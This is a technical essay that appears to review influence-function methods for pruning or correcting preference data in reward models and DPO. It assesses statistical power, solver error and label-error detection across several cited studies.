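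Even with a perfect solver, the mean scores would have some sampling error, because a different 100 validation pairs would give somewhat different means. If a training pair's scores have a standard deviation of s across validation pairs, the mean of 100 has a standard error of s/10. A training pair whose true mean is 0.1s would get the wrong sign about 16% of the time. This matters little for pairs with the most extreme scores, but a curator who deletes 30% of the data also deletes many pairs with weaker scores.

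### What pruning did to accuracy

Deleting the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over training on all the data. Deleting 15% left accuracy about the same as with all the data, or very slightly better. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias state that the gains over the full dataset are not statistically significant. They also write that influence beat the other pruning methods at 10%, but give no test for that difference. Gradient similarity did about as well as random deletion at finding harmful pairs.

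A gain of 1.5 points would be valuable if real. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised reward-model accuracy by about 1.1 points, so a 1.5-point gain would otherwise take about 2.6 times as much data. By the same rule, deleting a random 10% should lower accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Both estimates are rough because their models were mostly larger and received the posts as input.

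Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also deleted the pairs that each method rated most helpful, to test the other end of the ranking, which matters for selecting a small training set. Deleting the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance (50%), while deleting the same share by influence reduced it only to about 56%, so gradient similarity was better at finding the most helpful pairs.

The gap between 50% and 56% on helpful pairs is the clearest difference between the two methods in the paper. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of that gap is about 2.2 points even if the two models' errors are unrelated, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors. The evidence that conjugate gradient did worse on helpful pairs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did better on harmful ones.

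### How large a gain 1,000 test pairs can detect

The plot of the harmful-pair results in Fein and Aranguiz-Dias covers accuracies from 62% to 70%. Suppose the reward model's accuracy rises from 65% to 66.5% after pruning. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.5 points for p = 0.65 and n = 1,000. The gain is about as large as the standard error of either accuracy. If the two models were tested on separate samples of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be 2.1 points.

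Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions needed to detect a difference δ. Detecting it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference, takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · Var / δ²,

where Var is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one question. For separate samples, Var is the sum of the two variances, 0.65 · 0.35 + 0.665 · 0.335 = 0.450. With δ = 0.015, n is about 15,700, so each model would need roughly 16,000 test pairs. That is more than the whole filtered dataset.

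With only 1,000 pairs per model, the chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points is about 11%. A significant result would also be misleading, because the measured difference would have to exceed 4.2 points, nearly three times the true gain. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) similarly warns that in language model research, significant improvements in small tests probably exaggerate the true effect or even reverse it.

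A paired test needs fewer examples. All the reward models ranked the same 1,000 test pairs, so McNemar's test can compare two models using only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. The other pairs don't favour either model. The fewer pairs the models disagree on, the easier it is to detect a gain of a given size, as the table shows for 1.5 points.

| Share of test pairs on which the models disagree | Standard error of the difference with 1,000 pairs | Test pairs needed for 80% power |
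|---|---|---|
| 45% (unrelated errors) | 2.1 points | 15,700 |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 7,000 |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 3,500 |
| 6% | 0.8 points | 2,100 |
| 3% | 0.5 points | 1,000 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired formula. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the paired variance is about p(1 − p) on many benchmarks. Both results suggest that detecting the 1.5-point gain would take between 7,000 and 8,000 test pairs.

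The two reward models here are probably more alike than two models on a leaderboard, since they start from the same checkpoint and share 90% of their training data. If their predictions differed on only 5% of the test pairs, the gain would mean that only the pruned model was right on about 33 pairs and only the original was right on about 18, which would be a significant difference. This test would take almost no compute because the predictions already exist. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias show a separate 95% interval for each model, so readers can't tell how often the two models' predictions differ.

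The test pairs may also be less independent than these calculations assume. Stiennon and colleagues collected several summaries of each post and sent labellers batches of comparisons, so one post can appear in several test pairs. Miller shows that ignoring this kind of clustering can make standard errors far too small. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored clustering.

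### Other runs and other cut-offs

Even a significant McNemar test would show only that one trained reward model is better than another, not that pruning by influence generally helps. A second run on the same data would give a different model. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best, because the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer affected the results. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias don't mention repeated runs, and their intervals account only for the choice of test pairs.

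By contrast, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which uses influence scores to filter out training examples that make a language model misbehave, reports 12 retraining runs for each filtering experiment, combining four random initialisations with three data orders. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, this variation alone would give the difference between two single runs a standard error of 1.4 points. Comparing averages of 12 runs each would reduce that to 0.4 points.

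Repeating the runs would have been feasible. Training on 90% of the data for three passes takes about 23,000 gradients, so 12 runs with influence pruning and 12 with random pruning would take about 550,000 gradients in total. Computing the influence scores can easily take that many Hessian-vector products, as the figures below show.

The 1.5-point gain is also the best result among several pruning levels. Suppose Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested six levels, from 5% to 30%, pruning had no effect at any of them, and each pruned model disagreed with the original on 20% of the test pairs. If the models' random errors were independent, the best of the six would still beat the original by about 1.3 points on average, which is close to the reported gain.

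One remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every pair of models, including pairs the user might not report. With Holm's method and six comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0083 instead of 0.05. A curator could also choose the pruning level on separate validation data and use the test set only once, for the chosen level.

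### The proposed explanation

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate about why gradient similarity did better on helpful pairs and influence did better on harmful ones. They suggest that the model learns something new from helpful pairs, in a flat part of parameter space where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity, so both methods work well. In their account, harmful pairs lie on steep slopes that conflict with the rest of the data, where curvature matters more.

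The mechanism has two problems. First, all the scores use the same Hessian, that of the average training loss, so curvature differs between directions, not between helpful and harmful pairs as such. Second, the damped inverse is far from the identity in flat directions. With damping of 0.01, it multiplies the gradient there by nearly 100. This matters little for a ranking, because multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change their order. The explanation could still work if the gradients of helpful pairs lay almost entirely in flat directions.

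But in that case, the two methods should agree about which pairs are most helpful. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that the two rankings overlapped strongly on the worst pairs, but on the best ones the overlap was close to what chance would produce. For two random selections of 10% of the data, that is about a tenth of the picks. The explanation also doesn't account for the large gap in accuracy after deleting the helpful pairs, since two methods that both identified those pairs well should have removed much the same data.

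The strong agreement on the worst pairs also makes the advantage of influence over gradient similarity hard to explain. If both methods would delete nearly the same pairs, the retrained models should have nearly the same accuracy. For example, if the two lists of 850 harmful pairs share 80% of their members, each training set of 7,650 pairs contains only 170 that the other lacks. These differences could account for the whole advantage, but random variation between training runs seems more likely.

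Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that local curvature matters more for finding harmful pairs than for finding helpful ones. But their ranking comparison suggests that using the Hessian changed the choice of helpful pairs much more than that of harmful ones, and made the ranking of helpful pairs worse.

### Solver error and short training

Solver error could produce this pattern. Suppose the solver's vector is a multiple of the validation gradient plus random error from the small batches. Each training pair's score is then its rescaled gradient similarity plus noise. If a few harmful pairs have similarity scores of around 5 and the most helpful pairs fall between −1 and −1.2, noise of 0.5 would keep the harmful pairs at the top of the list but change the order of the helpful ones. The two methods would then agree on the worst pairs and disagree on the best, and pruning helpful pairs by the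 noisy ranking would do less damage than pruning them by gradient similarity.

The scores may not be that lopsided, but there is reason to expect some lopsidedness. A pair that the model already ranks correctly has a smaller gradient than one it ranks incorrectly, so the harmful end of the ranking may contain more extreme scores. A histogram of the gradient-similarity scores would show whether it does.

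Stopping the solver too early is a less likely cause by itself. A very short run gives scores close to gradient similarity, so the two methods should agree at both ends of the ranking. Their disagreement on helpful pairs suggests either that the solver ran long enough for the curvature to substantially affect the scores, or that the small batches added a lot of noise.

A second possible cause, unrelated to the solver, is that training may have been too short. The influence formula describes a model whose training has converged, but this run had only about 206 steps, with 8,500 pairs, batches of 124 and three passes. The learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell towards zero. AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so few weights can have moved much more than 0.001 in total.

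For ordinary gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is possible to calculate how much a training pair affects the final parameters. If the pair's gradient stays constant, its effect along a direction of curvature m is proportional to

(1 − e^(−mT)) / m,

where T is the number of steps times the average learning rate. When mT is large, the expression is close to 1/m, the weight in the inverse Hessian. When mT is small, it is close to T, which is the same for every direction. Gradient similarity then predicts the effect of training better than influence does.

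With ordinary gradient descent, this run would have T ≈ 0.001, and even a direction with curvature 100 would get 95% of the weight of a flat one. AdamW takes larger steps than ordinary gradient descent when gradients are small, so the correct weighting probably lies between those of gradient similarity and the full inverse Hessian. If so, gradient similarity should also have identified harmful pairs well. The experiment found no evidence of this, but a test with 1,000 pairs could easily have missed it.

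*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that traditional influence measures score preference data too highly. The scores here may have the same flaw, which neither explanation covers, and it could also affect the top of the helpful list.

### The missing converged solve

Scores from a converged solution would help separate these explanations. If they ranked the helpful pairs differently from the mini-batch scores, and deleting the top 30% under the new ranking reduced accuracy to chance, solver error would be the likely cause. If the two rankings matched, solver error would be ruled out, and short training or some other mismatch with retraining would be more plausible.

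Fein and Aranguiz-Dias don't make this comparison. Their algorithm takes a maximum number of steps and a stopping tolerance as inputs, but they don't give a value for either or report any residuals.

The comparison needs only one solve, because the mean of the converged scores equals the score for the mean validation gradient. The table shows the estimated computation for 8,500 training pairs and 265 steps. The step count is only an illustration, taken from the earlier example with a condition number of 10,000, because Fein and Aranguiz-Dias don't report the condition number of their Hessian.

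| Calculation | Hessian-vector products for single pairs | Gradients for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mini-batch solves, scored separately | 530,000 | 850,000 |
| 100 mini-batch solves, with the vectors averaged first | 530,000 | 8,500 |
| One full-data solve on the mean gradient | 2.25 million | 8,500 |
| 100 full-data solves | 225 million | 8,500 |

The full-data solve takes about 2.3 million products, compared with 0.53 million for the 100 mini-batch solves. It takes 4.25 times as many for any number of steps, because each step uses 8,500 pairs rather than 100 batches of 20. With more than 425 validation pairs, one full-data solve on the mean gradient would take fewer products than a separate mini-batch solve for each pair.

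The actual difference in computation may have been smaller. The published algorithm recomputes the gradients of all the training pairs for each validation pair, which adds 850,000 gradients unless the program stores them. If it doesn't store them, and a gradient counts as one product, the mini-batch method takes about 1.4 million operations and the full-data solve about 2.3 million, or 1.6 times as many.

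A researcher could first average the 100 mini-batch solutions and compute the residual of the average over all the training data. This check takes only 8,500 Hessian-vector products, less than 2% of the number in the mini-batch solves.

The full-data solve could also fail, because damping of 0.01 may be too weak for this Hessian. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead would avoid this problem, but the researcher would have to run the mini-batch version with that matrix too to find out how much of any change came from the solver.

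## Other evidence from reward models and preference data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested conjugate-gradient scores on one small dataset, and the gain from pruning was too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers working with larger models and datasets have mostly used scores that take less compute, such as DataInf or plain gradient products. Their results show how well influence scores find bad labels and what happens to a model when someone acts on the scores, but they can't show how long a solver should run.

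### Finding labels that researchers had flipped

Min and colleagues planted errors in Anthropic's preference dataset and tried to find them. They built two training sets of 15,000 pairs each. For length bias, they took a fifth of the pairs and marked the longer answer as the winner, which flipped 6.56% of all labels, or 984. For sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that flatter or agree with the user, they had two language models rate every answer from 1 to 5, then flipped 4.17% of the labels, about 626, to favour the more sycophantic answer.

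They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set for four passes and scored the pairs with DataInf, which replaces the inverse of an average with the average of the inverses. To compress each gradient, they shuffled its entries, multiplied each one by a random sign and summed them within 65,536 bins. The compression hardly affected detection.

They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

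| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from validation pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

They also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores found more of the flipped labels than either model. The margin was smallest against GPT-4o on length, at 5.3%. Both models date from 2024, so a current model might do better.

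The length experiment lacks a simpler baseline, a rule that flags every pair in which the longer answer wins. This rule would find all 984 planted length errors, because the longer answer wins in each of them, but it would also flag most of the unflipped pairs. The longer answer wins in 57% of the validation pairs and, judging by the number of flips, in about 67% of the training pairs. With these shares, the rule's AUC would be between 0.64 and 0.69, higher than that of any detector in the table except influence. Influence scores therefore do more than detect length, but their advantage is smaller than it appears from the table.

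### How the validation set determines what counts as an error

The length scores used the 2,629 validation pairs in which the shorter answer had won. When Min and colleagues used the 3,492 pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, about as far below chance as it had been above. The flipped pairs moved from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, although the training data hadn't changed.

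The scores mostly measured whether a training pair had the same length preference as the validation set. If the scores detected wrong labels in general, they should have done so with either validation set, because the same pool of labellers produced both. Min and colleagues also suspect that the scores responded to verbosity more than to quality. Using all the validation pairs together still detected the flipped labels, though less well than using only those with a shorter winner.

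The AUC stopped improving at about 50 validation pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. A few dozen gradients are apparently enough to estimate a direction as simple as "shorter is better".

The source of the pairs mattered more than their number. When Min and colleagues used 145 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, choosing pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, the AUC for length fell to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT users and range from single keywords to long instructions, while Anthropic's are mostly plain questions. HelpSteer2's answers also come from a newer model. For a curator, 50 carefully checked pairs from the training distribution may therefore be more useful than a larger public validation set.

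### Checking the original labels by hand

Real errors may not follow a rule as planted ones do, so Min and colleagues also scored the data with its original labels. They then had four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, check the 100 pairs scored as most harmful. The annotators picked the more helpful answer in each pair, or declared a tie, without seeing the original label.

| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
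|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100, length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, length data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100, sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100, sycophancy data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

"Wrong" here means the annotators preferred the other answer. People often disagree about which answer is better, so some of these labels may reflect a difference in taste, especially in the sycophancy data, where annotators rejected a third of the random labels.

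The scores help reviewers find wrong labels. In the length data, a reviewer finds one wrong label for every 2.1 flagged pairs, compared with one for every 7.7 random pairs. In the sycophancy data, the figures are 1.8 and 3.0.

### What 47% precision means for deletion

Automatically deleting the top 100 length pairs would remove 47 wrong labels, but also 38 correct ones. To compare this with review, suppose each wrong label does as much harm as a correct label does good, and that ties don't matter. Deleting a wrong label then gains one unit, and correcting it gains two.

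| Action | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 100 random pairs | −56 | −26 |
| Delete the top 100 | +9 | +19 |
| Review the top 100, delete the wrong labels | +47 | +55 |
| Review the top 100, correct the wrong labels | +94 | +110 |

By this count, review and correction gains about ten times as much as automatic deletion in the length data. The +9 for deletion has a standard error of about 9, so deletion may gain nothing.

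The count weights all labels equally, whereas influence scores are meant to show which ones matter most. If the scores were accurate, deleting all 100 pairs would lower the validation loss, even though 38 of the labels are correct. But that loss covers only pairs in which the shorter answer won. A curator who wants a reward model that works well for all kinds of answers could still get a worse one by deleting them.

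Precision also falls further down the ranking, and a curator who deletes a tenth of the data removes 1,500 pairs, not 100. In the experiment with planted length errors, the threshold that catches 80% of the flipped labels has a false-alarm rate of 33.6%. It flags about 5,500 pairs, of which 787, or 14%, are planted errors. Some of the others must have been mislabelled from the start. If 13% of them were, as in the random sample, about a quarter of the flagged pairs have wrong labels. Deleting all the flagged pairs would still remove more than a third of the dataset, most of it correctly labelled or tied.

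The result would be better for a noisier dataset. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. If 30% of labels were wrong and the detection rates stayed the same, about half of the flagged pairs would be mislabeled. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because natural errors may not share a pattern.

Influence scores too noisy for judging single pairs can still help correct a labeller. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave two labellers the same four ratings of each answer, such as correctness and verbosity, but had them weight the ratings differently. The expert labelled 432 pairs and the non-expert labelled 8,218. The researchers split the non-expert's pairs at the median influence score and trained a linear classifier to tell the two halves apart by their ratings. They then used the classifier's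 weights as the non-expert's new labelling rule, which raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. This probably works because errors in thousands of scores largely average out when the scores are used to estimate only four weights.

### Retraining after correcting the labels

Min and colleagues also retrained the reward model, but after flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs instead of deleting the pairs. The table shows the results for length. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of validation pairs.

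| Training labels | Accuracy, shorter answer won | Accuracy, longer answer won | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Top 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Top 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on pairs where the shorter response was preferred rose by 14.2 points, exceeding the accuracy with the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the flips also corrected existing biased labels in the dataset. However, these same pairs determined which labels to flip, so they aren't an independent test.

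Accuracy on the other pairs fell, and overall accuracy stayed slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. If the published figures are correct, even the reward model trained on the original labels had not learned to predict the labellers' choices. Flipping labels mainly moved its preference from long answers to short ones. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Overall accuracy rose from 64.2% to 70.1%, compared with 67.9% for the original labels. However, these figures come from only 321 validation pairs, 171 of which were used to choose which labels to flip.

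Flipping a pair is also a much stronger intervention than deleting it. If the labelled winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, deletion removes a pull of 0.12, while flipping also adds a pull of 0.88 in the opposite direction. The total change is more than eight times as large, so these results don't show how much a curator would gain from deleting the same pairs.

### When the pairs rated most helpful do harm

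*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at ICLR 2026, tests the whole range of scores. The models learn from preference pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, but an answer's reward depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began.

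The score is a gradient product without an inverse Hessian, although the paper calls it "exact" influence when reporting computing times. It equals gradient similarity with the opposite sign, so a high value marks a helpful pair.

The researchers trained two small language models on 5,000 pairs and scored the pairs against 3,000 validation pairs. Then they split the training pairs into thirds by score, continued training on each third separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs:

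- With the lowest third, the test loss rose and the model came to prefer the rejected answers on average.
- With the middle third, the test loss fell steadily.
- With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average reward margin kept growing. The model was becoming very confident about some pairs at the expense of others.

They conclude that the middle third is the most valuable. Their *truncated influence function* keeps only pairs with scores between two thresholds, discarding both those rated most helpful and those rated most harmful.

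They attribute this to the validation set, which represents human preferences imperfectly, so the top third may overfit to its peculiarities. Ignoring curvature could have a similar effect, because a gradient product counts every further step in the same direction as equally useful, even though the loss soon stops falling in a steep direction. Repeating the experiment with an inverse Hessian would help separate the two explanations.

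Computing the scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters. For larger experiments, the researchers replaced the scores with two quantities that need no gradients: how much lower a pair's loss is under a model trained on the validation set, and the pair's current reward margin. They kept pairs in the middle range of both. For the smallest model, Pythia-410M, they retrained once with pairs selected by the scores and once with pairs selected by the two replacement quantities. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each retrained model to the same model before preference training.

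| Training data | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 75.3% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Random 56% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 70.6% |
| Middle range of gradient products | 85.4% | 86.2% | 84.4% |
| Middle range of both substitutes (56%) | 86.1% | 85.2% | 85.6% |

Gains of 10 to 16 points over training on all the data are far larger than the 1.5 points that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found, but they are gains in the quality of generated answers, not in a reward model's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the substitutes raised the win rate by an average of 8.8 points across four benchmarks. The paper's headline figure of 13.58% is a relative increase, so it can't be compared with these gains in points.

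The selection also worked with flawed validation data. Flipping up to 40% of the validation labels made the results worse, but in many cases they were still better than those from training on all the data. This may be partly because the reward margin doesn't depend on the validation set.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* also argues that a pair can help one model and harm another. The researchers found that the selections for different models overlapped only partly, and that they overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. This is plausible because both the gradients and the Hessian depend on the model. Partial overlap alone is weak evidence, because noisy scores would also reduce it. Training one model on the pairs selected for another would test the claim directly. Until someone does this for reward models, a curator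 shouldn't assume that scores from a small reward model apply to a larger one.

### Video ratings and harmful fine-tuning data

A single score can also hide opposite effects within one example. In *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026) trained a reward model that rates generated videos on five criteria, including visual quality and factual consistency. They computed self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, separately for each criterion and deleted every example with an extreme score on any of the five.

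This raised the average rank correlation with the reference ratings from 0.683 to 0.696, while pruning by one combined score lowered it to 0.678. The gain is evidence for keeping the qualities separate, but not for the accuracy of an inverse Hessian, because the method uses only gradients of the final linear layer. If the loss is squared error, the squared length of such a gradient is proportional to the squared prediction error times the squared length of the layer's input, so the score is closely related to the loss. Pruning by the loss for each quality raised the correlation to 0.687, about a third of the gain.

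In *PRISM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored ordinary fine-tuning examples, which pair a prompt with one answer. They mixed harmful examples, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, into the training data at rates from 1% to 50%. Training on such examples can make a model less honest in general. Their score uses the usual influence formula but gives more weight to target examples whose desired answer the model already tends to favour.

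Lin and colleagues removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and measured how often the model gave dishonest answers. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and data, the rate was 57.2% without filtering, 56.9% after random deletion and 53.1% after deletion by PRISM. Each figure in these averages comes from one training run, and random deletion alone changed the rate by as much as 5.5 points. But PRISM beat random deletion in 19 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other, which is unlikely to be chance. Even so, they advise using the scores to support decisions and having people review the selected or removed data.

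### Detection, audits and retraining as tests of accuracy

Min and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the error in their scores. DataInf's theoretical bound covers only the worst case, and measuring the actual error would require computing exact influence, which is infeasible for a large language model. They relied on practical tests instead.

Finding planted errors is a poor substitute for that measurement. Even exact influence scores wouldn't necessarily reach an AUC of 1, because some wrong labels do no harm, and a high AUC doesn't require accurate curvature. Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores are usually almost the same as gradient similarity. Plain gradient products might therefore have found the flipped labels about as well, but Min and colleagues didn't include them as a baseline.

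The human audit uses real errors instead of artificial ones, but it also tests labels rather than predicted changes in loss. The 38 correct labels among the top 100 don't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because training on a correctly labelled pair whose preferred response is longer can raise the loss on a validation set where the preferred responses are shorter.

Retraining measures the effect that a curator cares about, but a better model doesn't prove that the scores were accurate. The DPO models improved after training without the pairs scored as most helpful, when accurate scores should have made them worse. Methods with similar detection accuracy can also lead to very different models after retraining. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a language model asked to identify harmful examples had an average AUC of 0.63, close to PRISM's 0.66. But filtering by the language model's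 judgements left the dishonesty rate at 57.0%, about the same as without filtering. PRISM had an advantage in this comparison because it used target examples derived from the honesty benchmark.

A stricter test would compare the predicted change in validation loss with the measured one. If a curator deletes 984 of 15,000 pairs with a mean score of 0.5, the predicted fall in loss is 0.033. Researchers could make this comparison for several groups of deleted pairs, using gradient similarity, DataInf and a converged conjugate-gradient solve on the same reward model, to measure how much accuracy the inverse Hessian adds.
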